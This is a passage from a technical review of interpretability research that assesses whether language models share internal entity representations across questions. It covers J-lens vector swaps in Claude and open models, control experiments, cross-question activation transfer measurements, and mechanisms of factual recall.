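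Part of this correlation follows from the formula. The size of the edit is proportional to c_s − c_t, and an entity with a low loading will usually have a small coordinate. The swap then barely changes the activation, so we would expect it to fail even if the model used only the small part of the entity's representation that the swap changed. Loading helps predict where the method will work, but the correlation can't show that entities with low loadings lack a shared representation.

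The paper offers two explanations for the failures with number words. The model might compute with small whole numbers outside the J-space, in which case editing their J-lens vectors would miss the representation it uses. Or it might have a shared representation of a number such as three that doesn't line up with the vector for the token "three".

Other results in the paper suggest that not all arithmetic happens elsewhere. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In a different task, the model reported that a line of text had 46 characters. After a swap that moved the coordinates for counts in the forties to the corresponding counts in the sixties, it reported 65. So the model can use J-lens vectors for numbers, at least when it has to report a number it has computed. The small numbers in the 192 trials were words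 in the prompt, and the model may treat them differently.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by finding the number representation another way. They could average the model's activations over many prompts that involve three, do the same for seven, and swap the averages. If the swap redirected the answers, they could split the averages into parts inside and outside the J-space and test each part. An effect that persisted with the J-space held fixed would support the first explanation, while an effect carried by J-lens vectors for other words would support the second. The paper reports tests of this kind on two-hop questions, but not for the number words.

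### Whether the new vector brings the answer with it

A swap can succeed without the model retrieving any fact about the new country. The vector for "China" might overlap with the vector for "Beijing" because the two words often occur together. Adding the "China" vector would then directly raise the score of "Beijing", and the model would answer correctly without retrieving China's capital.

Anthropic's researchers tested this objection on two-hop questions, in which the entity is an unstated step. For example, to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to infer that the animal is a spider. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6.

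They then assembled 50 such questions and swapped each unstated entity for a random one from the same category. The answer for the new entity became the most probable output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 questions, the 70% rate has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points, so the gap between Haiku and the larger models is suggestive at most. Vectors from the logit lens or the tuned lens redirected the answer substantially less often in all three models.

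To test whether swapping "spider" for "ant" worked only because it also replaced a hidden "8" with "6", the researchers compared swapping the unstated animals with swapping the answers. They applied each swap over different ranges of layers and measured how much it shifted the model's output. If the animal swap worked only by changing the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the animal swap took effect about 17% earlier at the median, which fits a model that first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

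The comparison of depths covers only trials on Sonnet 4.5 in which the swap succeeded. Because the reported gap is a median, the gap could be small or absent for some questions. The comparison makes a hidden answer unlikely as the general explanation, but overlap between the vectors could still contribute to the effect.

The averaged vectors for unstated entities, described in the previous section, provide a second control. The prompts behind each average asked different questions, so no single answer should dominate it. Swapping the part of these vectors inside the J-space redirected far more answers than swapping the rest, and about as many as swapping plain J-lens vectors, which worked on 60% of the same questions.

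The researchers found a similar pattern when the model had no fact to retrieve. They asked it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping J-lens vectors put the new item among the model's five most probable outputs in 88% of trials. Swapping the J-space part of an averaged concept vector did so in 59% of trials, and swapping the part outside J-space did so in 5%. When the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, swapping the outside part had no effect.

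### How far the controls cover one-step questions

These controls concern unstated entities or the naming of a concept. "The capital of France is" differs from both because the text names the country and the model needs only one step to answer. The objection is also harder to dismiss for such questions, because the vector for "China" might overlap with the vectors for "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". The swap would then make all three words more likely in every prompt, and the rest of the prompt would determine which one ranked highest.

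Suppose the capital prompt gives "Paris" a score of 10, "Beijing" 8 and "Asia" 1, while the continent prompt gives "Europe" 10, "Asia" 8 and "Beijing" 1. If the swap adds 3 to both "Beijing" and "Asia", the top answers become "Beijing" for the first prompt and "Asia" for the second, each with a score of 11. Both answers are right for China, but the model has not looked up any fact about China. The wording of each question had already limited the likely answers to capitals or to continents.

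This possibility might also help explain the differences between categories. Country names very often appear with the names of their capitals and languages, so a country's vector may overlap with the vectors of its answers more than an animal's or a number's does. Loading would then be only one reason countries swapped so well.

A good test here too would be to compare depths by swapping France for China in one set of runs and Paris for Beijing in another, then checking whether the first swap takes effect earlier. Researchers could also measure the overlap between v_China and v_Beijing and remove it before making the swap. The paper compares depths only for two-hop questions, where the model has to infer the entity. Its evidence that an entity's vector acts before the model has computed the answer is therefore weaker for the 48 country trials, where the text names the country.

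Two-hop questions give some indirect support, because they show that the model can turn an internal representation of an entity into facts about it. It would be strange if the vector for China worked through this mechanism in a two-hop question but only through overlapping words in a one-step question. It might work both ways in one-step questions, and the relative sizes of the two effects are unknown.

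### Pathways the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised a different objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Replacing part of an activation can change a model's output by activating a pathway that the model does not use for the task. A researcher could then control the answer without having found how the model produces it.

A case with two numbers shows how this can happen. Let the first number of an activation be 1 for France and −1 for China, but suppose that no later layer reads it. The second number can push the output towards "Paris" or "Beijing", but it's 0 for both countries, so the model never uses it to tell them apart. A researcher tests the diagonal direction u = (0.71, 0.71). The France activation, (1, 0), has a component of 0.71 along u, and the China activation, (−1, 0), has a component of −0.71. Replacing the first component with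 the second gives

(1, 0) − 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, −1)

The edit changes the output because it moves the second number to −1, a value it doesn't have for either country. The diagonal separates the countries because of the first number and affects the answer because of the second. The diagonal therefore looks like a representation of the country, even though the model's own computation never depended on it.

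J-lens vectors are partly protected against this. The component of v_France along any direction e equals (J e) · w_France, where J is the average map to the final residual stream and w_France is the output direction for "France". If e has no average effect on the final stream, J e is zero and v_France has no component along e. In the example, J-lens vectors would therefore have no component along the first number. Their coordinates would depend only on the second number and would be 0 for both countries, so swapping them would change nothing. A vector from a probe or a difference between averages lacks this protection, because those methods would pick up the first number.

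But the protection depends on an average over general text. A direction might affect the output in many contexts yet have no effect when the model names France's capital. The model could get that answer directly from the words "capital" and "France", and use the J-lens vector for France only in harder questions. Swapping in the vector for China would then activate the computation used for harder questions, and its output might override the direct answer. This concern is realistic because suppressing J-lens directions barely affects many simple tasks.

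Even on this view, the country results would reveal something about reuse. A swap that produces China's capital, language and continent must reach computations that can turn the vector for China into each of those answers, whether by retrieving facts or through overlapping words. But the swap can't establish that the model normally uses the vector to answer these questions. Double-strength swaps are more open to the objection than ordinary ones, because they can push a coordinate below zero.

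### The same swap in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers can only repeat the experiment on other models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains assessments invited by Anthropic. The contribution by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the original paper's findings on an open-weight model.

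*JLence*, a code repository on GitHub, repeats the swap from France to China on three smaller open models. In each model, the most probable answers about the capital, language, continent and currency changed to ones that fit China. In Google's Gemma-2-9b, the top answer for the capital changed from "Paris" (probability 0.45) to "Beijing" (0.42), and the top answer for the language changed from "French" (0.63) to "Mandarin" (0.64).

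The repository adds a control that the 192 trials lack. In those trials, the entity in the prompt was always the one that the researchers swapped out. They can't show what the edit does to a question about a third country. *JLence* applies the swap from France to China to a question about Germany, where the answer should stay "Berlin":

| Model | A question about France | The same edit on a question about Germany |
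|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | "Europe" at 0.70 becomes "Asia" at 0.70 | "Berlin" falls from 0.48 to 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Europe" at 0.88 becomes "Asia" at 0.90 | "Beijing" reaches only about 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9b | "Paris" at 0.45 becomes "Beijing" at 0.42 | "Berlin" at 0.58 becomes "Beijing" at 0.72 |

Two of the three models failed the control. In Gemma-2-9b, the edit turned Germany into China at least as thoroughly as it turned France into China. *JLence* attributes this to correlated directions for European countries and describes the edit in that model as replacing "European country" with China.

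The formula shows how that can happen. With the earlier vectors for France and China, let v_Germany = (0.8, 0, 0.6), which overlaps with v_France by 0.8. An activation about Germany might be twice this vector, (1.6, 0, 1.2). Although this activation represents only Germany, the method assigns France a coordinate of 1.6 because it uses only the France and China vectors. The edit then adds 1.6 × (−0.4, 0.8, 0) and gives (0.96, 1.28, 1.2). The dot product with v_Germany drops from 2 to about 1.49, while the one with v_China rises from 0.96 to 1.6, so the activation now points more towards China than towards Germany.

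Even when the control fails, one edit still redirects four kinds of answer, which is evidence that the questions share something. But the failure weakens the claim that they share a representation of France. The questions might all depend on a direction that France has in common with its neighbours, with finer distinctions stored elsewhere. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed the control, so failure is not inevitable. The results don't form a trend with size, because the largest model failed and belongs to a different family.

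These results come from one repository, cover only a handful of prompts, and haven't been peer reviewed. The script can try several strengths, but the repository doesn't list the strength used for each published probability. The results still show that the basic effect doesn't depend on Claude's size or on Anthropic's own code.

### From text to images

A picture can indicate a country without naming it, so models that handle both images and text allow a broader test. Huang and Wang (2026) extended the J-lens to these vision-language models in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*. One part of their method reads the network that processes the image, and the other reads the language model that combines the image with a question. Both parts translate activations into the same vocabulary, so researchers can directly compare an object in a picture with a word in a text.

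Huang and Wang's edits to the concepts found in this way could redirect answers to questions that required several steps of reasoning, or affect several aspects of the model's later reasoning. They report these cross-task effects in vision-language models of different sizes and from more than one family. If the effects hold for countries in particular, they would suggest that later computations can use the same representation whether a country appears as a name or a picture.

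They also found that the effects generally became stronger when they represented a concept by a set of words instead of just its name. This would be expected if a model spreads an entity over several word-linked directions, which could be another reason for some of the failures among the 192 trials. However, if the set for France included "French" and the set for China included "Chinese", the edit would insert the answer to the question about language. Researchers have to keep the answers out of the sets if they want to test whether the model retrieves those answers itself.

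### Replacing, adding and deleting

The basic swap needs a J-lens vector for each entity, but a name of several tokens has none. Anthropic's researchers tried their template lens, which derives vectors for whole words from passages that lead up to them. They asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a prompt about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names failed on both prompts. Across 112 pairs of entities, 59 of them with longer names, success with the J-lens dropped significantly for the longer names, while success with the template lens did not drop significantly.

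*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces a method that needs less compute and tests it on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers put the concept into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember it, followed by an unrelated sentence. They average the activations over selected positions in that sentence and subtract the usual activations at those positions. Only the concept varies between prompts, so the resulting vector should reflect the concept. Finally, they use the average Jacobians to convert this vector to the layer where they want to intervene.

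Gong and colleagues tested swaps on 1,200 pairs of two-hop prompts. The prompts in each pair used the same relation but required different unstated concepts. They swapped the concepts in both directions, for 2,400 trials per model. In each trial, they removed the source concept from the activation and added the target concept. They set the amount added according to the target's strength in its own prompt, whereas Anthropic's swap uses the amount that the source had.

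They also ran the two halves of the edit separately. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the new answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens and the old answer was not. This test is more lenient on the new answer than Anthropic's, which requires the new answer to rank first, but it adds a condition on the old answer.

| Model | Replace | Add only | Delete only | Add a random direction |
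|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.2 | 31.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.9 | 24.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15.7 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.0 | 54.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Full replacement worked best in every model. Adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect, so the new answer depends on the particular concept added. Results varied widely between models, with Qwen3.6-27B far behind the others. A version built on the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens meant to work better in early layers, gave similar rates, from 18.9% to 59.4%.

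Adding the target country produced most of the rise in the new answer's rank. In Llama-3.1-8B, the new answer reached the top ten in 45.5% of trials with full replacement and in 39.6% with addition alone. Deletion mainly helped remove the old answer, which stayed in the top ten in 38.7% of trials after addition alone but in 17.2% after full replacement. In the largest model, addition alone had nearly the same effect as full replacement.

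Addition shows that later layers can use a concept when researchers supply it, but it doesn't answer the objection about unused pathways. Deletion comes closer to testing whether the model was relying on the original concept. After deletion alone, the old answer left the top ten in 57% to 70% of trials, depending on the model, which suggests that the model often did rely on that concept. But the random control applies only to addition. There was no random deletion of the same size for comparison, so some of that loss might come from general damage to the activation.

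Their results with the template lens differ sharply from Anthropic's. Full replacement with template-lens vectors met the same standard in only 1.4% to 9.8% of trials. In Claude, the template lens worked about as well as the J-lens, or better, on single-token concepts. The studies used different models, questions and criteria, so it isn't clear whether the method transfers poorly or details of its construction matter. Either way, a failed swap with template-lens vectors is weak evidence that a model has no usable representation of the entity.

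Both prompts in each pair ask for the same relation, so these 2,400 trials test whether a concept controls the answer to one kind of question at a time. They don't test whether the same vector for a country with a longer name, such as Burkina Faso, would redirect the answers to questions about its capital, language and continent.

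## Measuring how much of an entity change carries from one question to another

The tests described so far are coarse because they judge a swap only by which answer scores highest. Suppose "Beijing" starts 6 units behind "Paris" in a question about the capital of France, and replacing "France" with "China" in the question would put it 4 units ahead, a change of 10. An internal edit that reproduces 65% of this change leaves "Beijing" 0.5 units ahead and counts as a success, just as an edit that reproduced all of it would. An edit that reproduces 55% leaves "Beijing" 0.5 units behind and counts as a failure, although it is almost as good as the 65% edit.

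### Exchanging an entity's activations between prompts

Success rates on this kind of test can be very high. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, treated factual recall as a function that takes an entity as input and outputs an attribute. To find which activations play each role, they added noise to the input vectors of the entity, the relation or both. They then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. In Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have 32 layers each, the activations that carried the entity were mostly at its own tokens, in layers 0 to 14.

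Wang and Xu then exchanged these activations between prompts about different relations. For example, they might record the activations for "China" in a prompt about its currency and use them to replace those for "France" in a prompt about its capital. The exchange succeeds if the model's most probable next token is the one it would give if the second prompt named China. Across six relations and two wordings, 92.4% to 97.3% of exchanges succeeded. For capitals, the rates were 97.1% and 96.5%. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark for separating an entity's attributes, also uses this kind of exchange.

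An activation recorded for one question therefore works in another, at least well enough to select the first token of the answer. Two of Wang and Xu's choices made success more likely. They kept only facts the model already completed correctly in both wordings, which left 168 of 253 country capitals for Llama2-7B. They also included the earliest layers, where the activation at a name holds little more than the name itself, so swapping activations there is close to editing the text.

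### Hidden reuse and direct reuse

Chen and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail test with a measurement. They recorded what changes inside the model when one entity replaces another in a source question, and added that change to a target question that still named the original entity. They then wrote the new entity into the target question and compared the two effects. With France and China, the procedure would be:

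1. Run "What is the currency of France?" and "What is the currency of China?", and record the residual stream at every token halfway through the layers.
2. Subtract the first record from the second: Δ = H(source, China) − H(source, France).
3. Add Δ to the activations of "What is the capital of France?" at the same depth, and run the remaining layers.
4. Run "What is the capital of China?" and compare.

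H and Δ each have one row per token. The researchers combined the changes from two source questions, giving more weight to the one whose final activation was closer to the target's. In the main tests, they stretched or compressed the rows from the name onwards to fit the target, because the questions differ in wording. The old and new names always had the same number of tokens.

Chen and colleagues call this hidden reuse. They compare it with direct reuse, which adds the change in the source question's output scores to the target's output scores. Both methods start from the same source questions, but they differ in which question's later layers turn the internal change into an answer. Direct reuse uses the layers processing the currency question, so it might raise the score for "yuan" when the target asks for a capital. Hidden reuse uses the layers processing the capital question, and it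 should come closer to the real replacement if those layers can use a representation of China that came from a currency question.

### Shared and relation-selective changes

The measurement compares two answers that are both true of the new entity. For the capital question, the contrast would be

c = log P(Beijing) − log P(yuan)

and δc is the amount by which the replacement changes it. The currency question uses the same answers in the opposite order. Where there are several published answers to a question, the researchers add up their probabilities. The unit is the nat: a rise of 1 nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7. The error of a prediction is the distance between the predicted δc and the real one. A prediction of no change sets the baseline, and the share removed is 1 minus the ratio of the method's mean error to the baseline's.

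This measure rules out one explanation that the country swaps left open, which is that the vector for China raises "Beijing" and "Asia" equally in every prompt. Raising both answers equally would not change the difference between them, so it would remove none of the error in predicting that difference.

Unequal boosts are harder to exclude, because an edit might raise "Beijing" more than "yuan" whatever the question. To separate this from a real difference between the questions, Chen and colleagues split the two changes into two components:

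s = (δc₁ + δc₂)/2

h = (δc₁ − δc₂)/2

The relation-selective component, s, measures how far each question moves towards its own kind of answer. The shared component, h, measures how far both questions move towards the same answer.

Let the real changes be 3 for the capital question and −1 for the currency question. The negative number means that "Beijing" gained on "yuan" in the currency question too. Both questions moved towards "Beijing", by 3 and by 1, so h = 2 and s = 1. Now suppose a transfer predicts 2 and −2, which is an identical push of 2 towards "Beijing" in both questions. Its results are:

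| | Real | Predicted | Error if predicting no change | Error of the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital question | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Currency question | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the two questions | | | 2 | 1 |
| Shared component h | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation-selective component s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The transfer halves the mean error but reproduces nothing that distinguishes the two questions. Chen and colleagues show that the mean error of such a pair always equals the larger of its two component errors, shared and relation-selective. A method that improves only the shared component can therefore keep lowering the mean error until the relation-selective error becomes the larger.

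### How much of the change carries over

Chen and colleagues took factual questions from ZsRE, a public dataset, and arranged them in blocks. Each block combines two replacements with two relations, giving four targets. One block from an earlier stage of the project replaces the software SLIB with JDeveloper and asks about developers and programming languages. The main results use 35 blocks. Two later cohorts, of 33 and 31 blocks, use new entities but mostly the same relations and wordings. The researchers tested instruction-tuned models from three families, each in a small and a larger size.

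On the first cohort, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a baseline error of 2.87 nats. Hidden reuse from questions about the other relation lowered the error by 45%, to 1.57, while direct reuse raised it slightly, to 2.92. As a control, the researchers transferred the change for the block's other pair of entities, and the error rose to 3.27. The improvement therefore depended on which entity the transferred change represented.

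With plain-text prompts, hidden reuse removed 38–51% of the error in the Qwen and Llama models across the three cohorts. The gains were uneven, and on the last cohort the small models did not reliably beat a prediction of no change. In Gemma, hidden reuse with plain text removed at most 22% of the error and sometimes increased it. These prompts left out the beginning-of-sequence token that Gemma normally receives. With that token restored, hidden reuse removed 58–69%. The token also made Gemma much better at answering the questions. On the first cohort, the 2-billion-parameter model ranked a right answer for the new entity first among the scored answers in 91 of 140 edited targets, up from 42 without the token. The poor plain-text result therefore reflects the input format more than whether Gemma shares representations. The token also made the real changes larger, so the percentages with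 and without it are not strictly comparable.

The relation-selective component carried over much less reliably. The table shows the percentage of each error that hidden reuse removed on the first cohort, with negative numbers where the error grew. Qwen has no beginning-of-sequence token to restore.

| Model | Overall, plain | Selective, plain | Overall, token restored | Selective, token restored |
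|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45 | 9 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49 | −11 | 57 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | −10 | 68 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 50 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 20 | 41 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14 | −7 | 65 | 49 |

Llama-3.2-1B with plain text resembles the worked example because hidden reuse removed half the overall error but slightly increased the selective error. In all three small models with plain text, the uncertainty intervals for the reduction in selective error included zero or lay below it in every cohort. Most of the transfer in these models was a shift that both questions shared.

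The larger Qwen and Llama models did better. On the two fresh cohorts, hidden reuse removed 34–36% of their selective error, while the change for the wrong pair of entities removed between −9% and 5%. The wrong-pair control matters because most real selective changes were positive, so a method that gave every question a small constant push towards its own answers would have passed the study's significance tests for selectivity. That method would have worked equally well with the wrong entities.

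Direct reuse performed badly in these comparisons partly because its source questions were about a different relation from the target question. When both were about the same relation, hidden reuse's advantage over direct reuse shrank from 0.55–5.05 nats to 0.20–0.90 nats, excluding plain-text Gemma. A planned test of the remaining advantage failed in all six models. Passing a change through the target's layers therefore helps clearly when the two questions are about different relations, but may add little when they are about the same one.

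A shift in log probabilities is also limited evidence of transfer. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of attention heads, treats a shift that leaves the order of the answers unchanged as a sign that an edit affects the model, but not as proof that it transfers a computation. Chen and colleagues' controls partly address this concern, because a generic disturbance would not favour the right entity. However, their main result is about the size of a shift, and even a large shift may not change the answer.

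### The change at the entity's own tokens

Hidden reuse adds changes at the name and at the tokens after it. To find out which of them carry over, Chen and colleagues transferred only the rows for the entity's tokens, copying them one to one. They took these rows from questions about the other relation, from questions about the target's own relation, and from the neutral prompts "Tell me about X." and "What do you know about X?". They also tested the change that the real replacement causes at those tokens in the target question itself. This is the natural standard for a transfer confined to the name. At half depth, the percentages of the overall error removed were:

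| Model | Other relation | Same relation | Neutral prompts | Target's own change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36 | 35 | 35 | 41 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41 | 40 | 39 | 42 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53 | 54 | 51 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 32 | 28 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 56 | 53 | 58 |

A change transferred from another question worked almost as well as the target question's own change, regardless of what the source question asked. This is good evidence that the model forms much the same representation at an entity's tokens whatever the question. Even the target's own change removed at most 58% of the error, so a large part of the error left after a transfer doesn't come from differences between the questions. Halfway through the model's layers, later tokens already contain information that depends on the old name, and editing only the name's tokens doesn't remove it.

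The changes at later tokens are more specific to the question. Seven-eighths of the way through Gemma-2-9B, the target's own change at these tokens removed 86% of the error, while the change from the other relation removed 13%. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports a compatible result from a different experiment, where information about the entity was available early at its own token but determined the answer at the final token only late in the network.

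These figures describe the overall contrast, most of which comes from the shared component. They aren't enough on their own to show that the model uses the representation to find the kind of answer the receiving question calls for.

### One change added to two questions

The paper's most direct evidence on that point comes from adding the same change to two questions. Chen and colleagues averaged the changes at the entity's tokens from the two neutral prompts, then added this average, unaltered, to both target questions about the same replacement. With countries, the change from "Tell me about France." to "Tell me about China." would be added to a question about France's capital and a question about its currency.

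If the change only raised the output scores of certain words by fixed amounts, the relation-selective component would be zero for one-token answers. The contrast would rise by some amount d in the capital question and fall by d in the currency question, because the second contrast reverses the answers, giving (d − d)/2 = 0. So if the capital question moves towards "Beijing" and the currency question towards "yuan", the difference must come from how the model uses the change in each question. Ordinary hidden reuse gives less certain evidence because the two targets receive changes from different sources, and those changes may already favour particular answers.

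The neutral change lowered the relation-selective error in 60 to 83 of the 99 blocks, depending on the model. Across the six models, the average reduction was roughly 18% to 50% of the baseline, ranging from 0.16 nats in Llama-3.2-1B to 1.69 in Qwen2.5-7B. Random changes of the same size, again identical in both questions, had much smaller effects, as did the neutral change for the block's other pair of entities. No control lowered this error by more than 0.22 nats. The results for Llama-3.2-1B were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for all the tests in the project.

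The receiving question therefore contributes to the answer, but the model may not have to look up the capital from scratch. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that an entity's representation is already rich in related information when it reaches the last position. Converting GPT-2's representation of Iron Man to words gave "Marvel", "Avenger" and "comics", among others. The neutral change might likewise carry information about both Beijing and the yuan, with each question determining which is used.

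Chen and colleagues also blocked attention from the answer positions to the entity's tokens in the layers above the edit. This left only 3–15% of the effect of the transferred entity tokens in Qwen and Llama, but more than half in Gemma. The answer positions in Qwen and Llama therefore depend heavily on attending directly to the entity's tokens, while in Gemma much of the information can reach them through other tokens. Blocking attention also disturbed the answers when no edit was made, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how much information takes each route.

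### Aligned changes and single vectors

All these transfers keep a separate change for each token of a name. Much work on steering models uses a single vector, which is easier to store and interpret. The simplest single-vector version in this study took the change at the last token of the name and added it at every position from the name onwards. In all six models, this did worse than predicting no change.

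The researchers then looked for a more effective single vector by trying 90 constructions that varied the vector's source, strength and position. For each model, they chose the construction that worked best on the first cohort and tested it on the other two. They compared it with a transfer that copies the changes at the entity's tokens one to one and stretches only the rows for the rest of the question. The figures are percentages of the overall error removed.

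| Model | Best single vector | Aligned changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 13 | 47 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38 | 65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 42 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48 | 70 |

The aligned changes did clearly better in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, where the difference was not significant. They also covered more positions and included information recorded along with the answer's earlier tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of treating each token separately. Still, when a name has several tokens, the best candidate for a shared representation may be a pattern across positions. The result doesn't apply directly to the lens-coordinate swaps of countries, which use single-token names and adjust the size of the edit at each position.

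### Why the two measures give different results

The type of edit is not the main reason for the gap between Wang and Xu's success rates of over 90% and Chen and colleagues' 38–51%. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the entity's activations outright, as Wang and Xu did, and by their own measure the results differed from those of adding a change to the activations by at most 0.06 nats.

The measures differ much more. When Chen and colleagues compared only the most probable token straight after the question, replacing the entity's activations gave the same token as the real replacement for 75–89% of targets, compared with 13–44% for the unedited question. The 75–89% match is much closer to Wang and Xu's result. A first token can match even when the edit reproduces only part of the shift between two complete answers. The choice of facts also matters, because Wang and Xu tested only facts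 that the models could already complete, while Chen and colleagues chose their questions without looking at the models' outputs.

As a result, the models would hardly ever give many of the answers that Chen and colleagues scored. In the small models with plain text, the median total probability of the scored answers ranged from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 250 million. The contrast between two such unlikely answers can change a lot without affecting what the model writes. This contrast is a valid measure of how far a response carries over, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model knows the fact.

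Matching freely generated text is a harder test. After one transfer from questions about the other relation, the generated answer matched the answer after the real replacement word for word in only 5–23% of cases, depending on the model. This low rate doesn't measure the quality of the shared representation alone, because exact matching penalises harmless differences in wording and, during generation, the edit lacked the information recorded along with the answer's earlier tokens. The researchers added a looser test after seeing their results, using only cases where the real replacement produced a published correct answer. The transfer also produced one in 28–81% of these cases, compared with 14–31% for the unedited question. Llama-3.2-1B barely improved, from 27% to 28%.

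The statistical results also warrant some caution. The preprint contains 223 planned tests, and 26 of its conclusions change if a single correction for multiple testing covers all of them. The plans were internal documents, and the researchers designed later experiments after seeing earlier results, often on the same questions. Relations and wordings recur across the cohorts, so the blocks are less independent than the tests assume. The shares removed describe transfer only halfway through these six models, the one depth used in the planned transfer tests, and only for English questions whose old and new names have the same number of tokens.

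## How later layers turn one representation into different answers

To complete "The capital of France is", a model has to combine information from "France" with information from "capital".

Each position can draw only on the text up to that point, so the vectors at "France" are identical at every layer in "France's capital is" and "France's currency is". The two computations can diverge only at later positions, and it remains unclear whether later layers use the same part of the France vector for both attributes. In "The capital of France is", the relation comes first and could already affect the vector at "France". This effect may be small, since Chen and colleagues found that changes at an entity's tokens carried over almost equally well from questions about either relation.

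### Enrichment, relation, extraction

The usual description of factual recall comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Geva and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), testing each on about 1,200 prompts it completed correctly. Their main method, attention knockout, was to stop the last position from attending to chosen tokens across a band of neighbouring layers and measure how far the probability of the answer fell.

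Blocking attention to the entity's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%. This second drop occurred in earlier layers than the first, whether the prompt put the entity or the relation first.

Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to convert the vector at the entity's last token into words. They took the top 50 and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the entity, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, while the input vectors of the entity's tokens gave about 19% at best in GPT-2. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLP blocks reduced the share by about 88%, while removing the output of attention reduced it by less than 30%. Early MLP blocks therefore add most of the related information, a step the researchers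 call enrichment. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so part of the measured rise could come from the lens becoming more accurate in later layers, though they think this is unlikely to explain all of it.

The researchers then converted what each attention block added at the last position into a ranking of words. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the top word in at least one layer matched the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. In the entity's own vector, the answer ranked only around 1,000th on average, so attention was doing more than copying the most prominent word. The rate of matches fell by up to half when the researchers gave attention the entity's vectors from early layers instead of the enriched ones.

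For example, MLP blocks at "France" add information about Paris, the euro and the French language to the vector there. The vector at "is" comes to represent a request for a capital, and attention heads use it to extract "Paris" from the vector at "France". A question about the currency could use the same "France" vector with a different request.

Later work has qualified the first step. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP blocks are important for recalling facts in GPT-style models, but found that Qwen-based models rely more on attention blocks than on MLP blocks. The stages may be similar across models even if different components carry them out.

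Enrichment can also depend on the rest of the prompt. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) used attention blocking on prompts that include a date. The date affected the answer both through the entity's tokens, which attended to it in early layers, and through the last position, which attended to it directly in later layers. In a prompt such as "In 1990, the currency of France was", the vector at "France" might therefore already represent France in 1990, when the currency was the franc. Different tasks can share a representation of France even if its contents vary with the context.

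### When the relation and the entity take effect

Attention knockout shows when information leaves the entity's tokens, but not when it starts to determine the answer. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal measured this by copying the vector at the last token from one prompt into another. The receiving prompt might ask for the capital of France. If the copied vector came from a prompt asking for France's language and the model answered "French", the vector had transferred the relation. If it came from one asking for Japan's capital and the model answered "Tokyo", it had transferred the entity's answer.

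Agarwal tested every other layer on eight kinds of prompt, covering capitals, languages, verb tenses, plurals and chemical symbols. The table gives the first layer where transfer succeeded more than 40% of the time both at that layer and at the next one tested.

| Model | Total layers | Relation transfers from layer | Entity transfers from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
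| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation came first in all four models, by 10 to 16 layers. The gap depends on the threshold and shrinks to 4–10 layers at 50%, but the order stayed the same at every threshold from 20% to 50%.

In a further test, Agarwal changed both the relation and the entity, copying the last-token vector from a question about Japan's language into the question about France's capital. If the vector already contained the answer, the model should have said "Japanese". At the best middle layer in each model, 79–86% of such transfers gave the equivalent of "French", which applies the copied relation to the original entity, and at most 11% gave the other prompt's answer. In late layers, the model usually gave the other prompt's answer.

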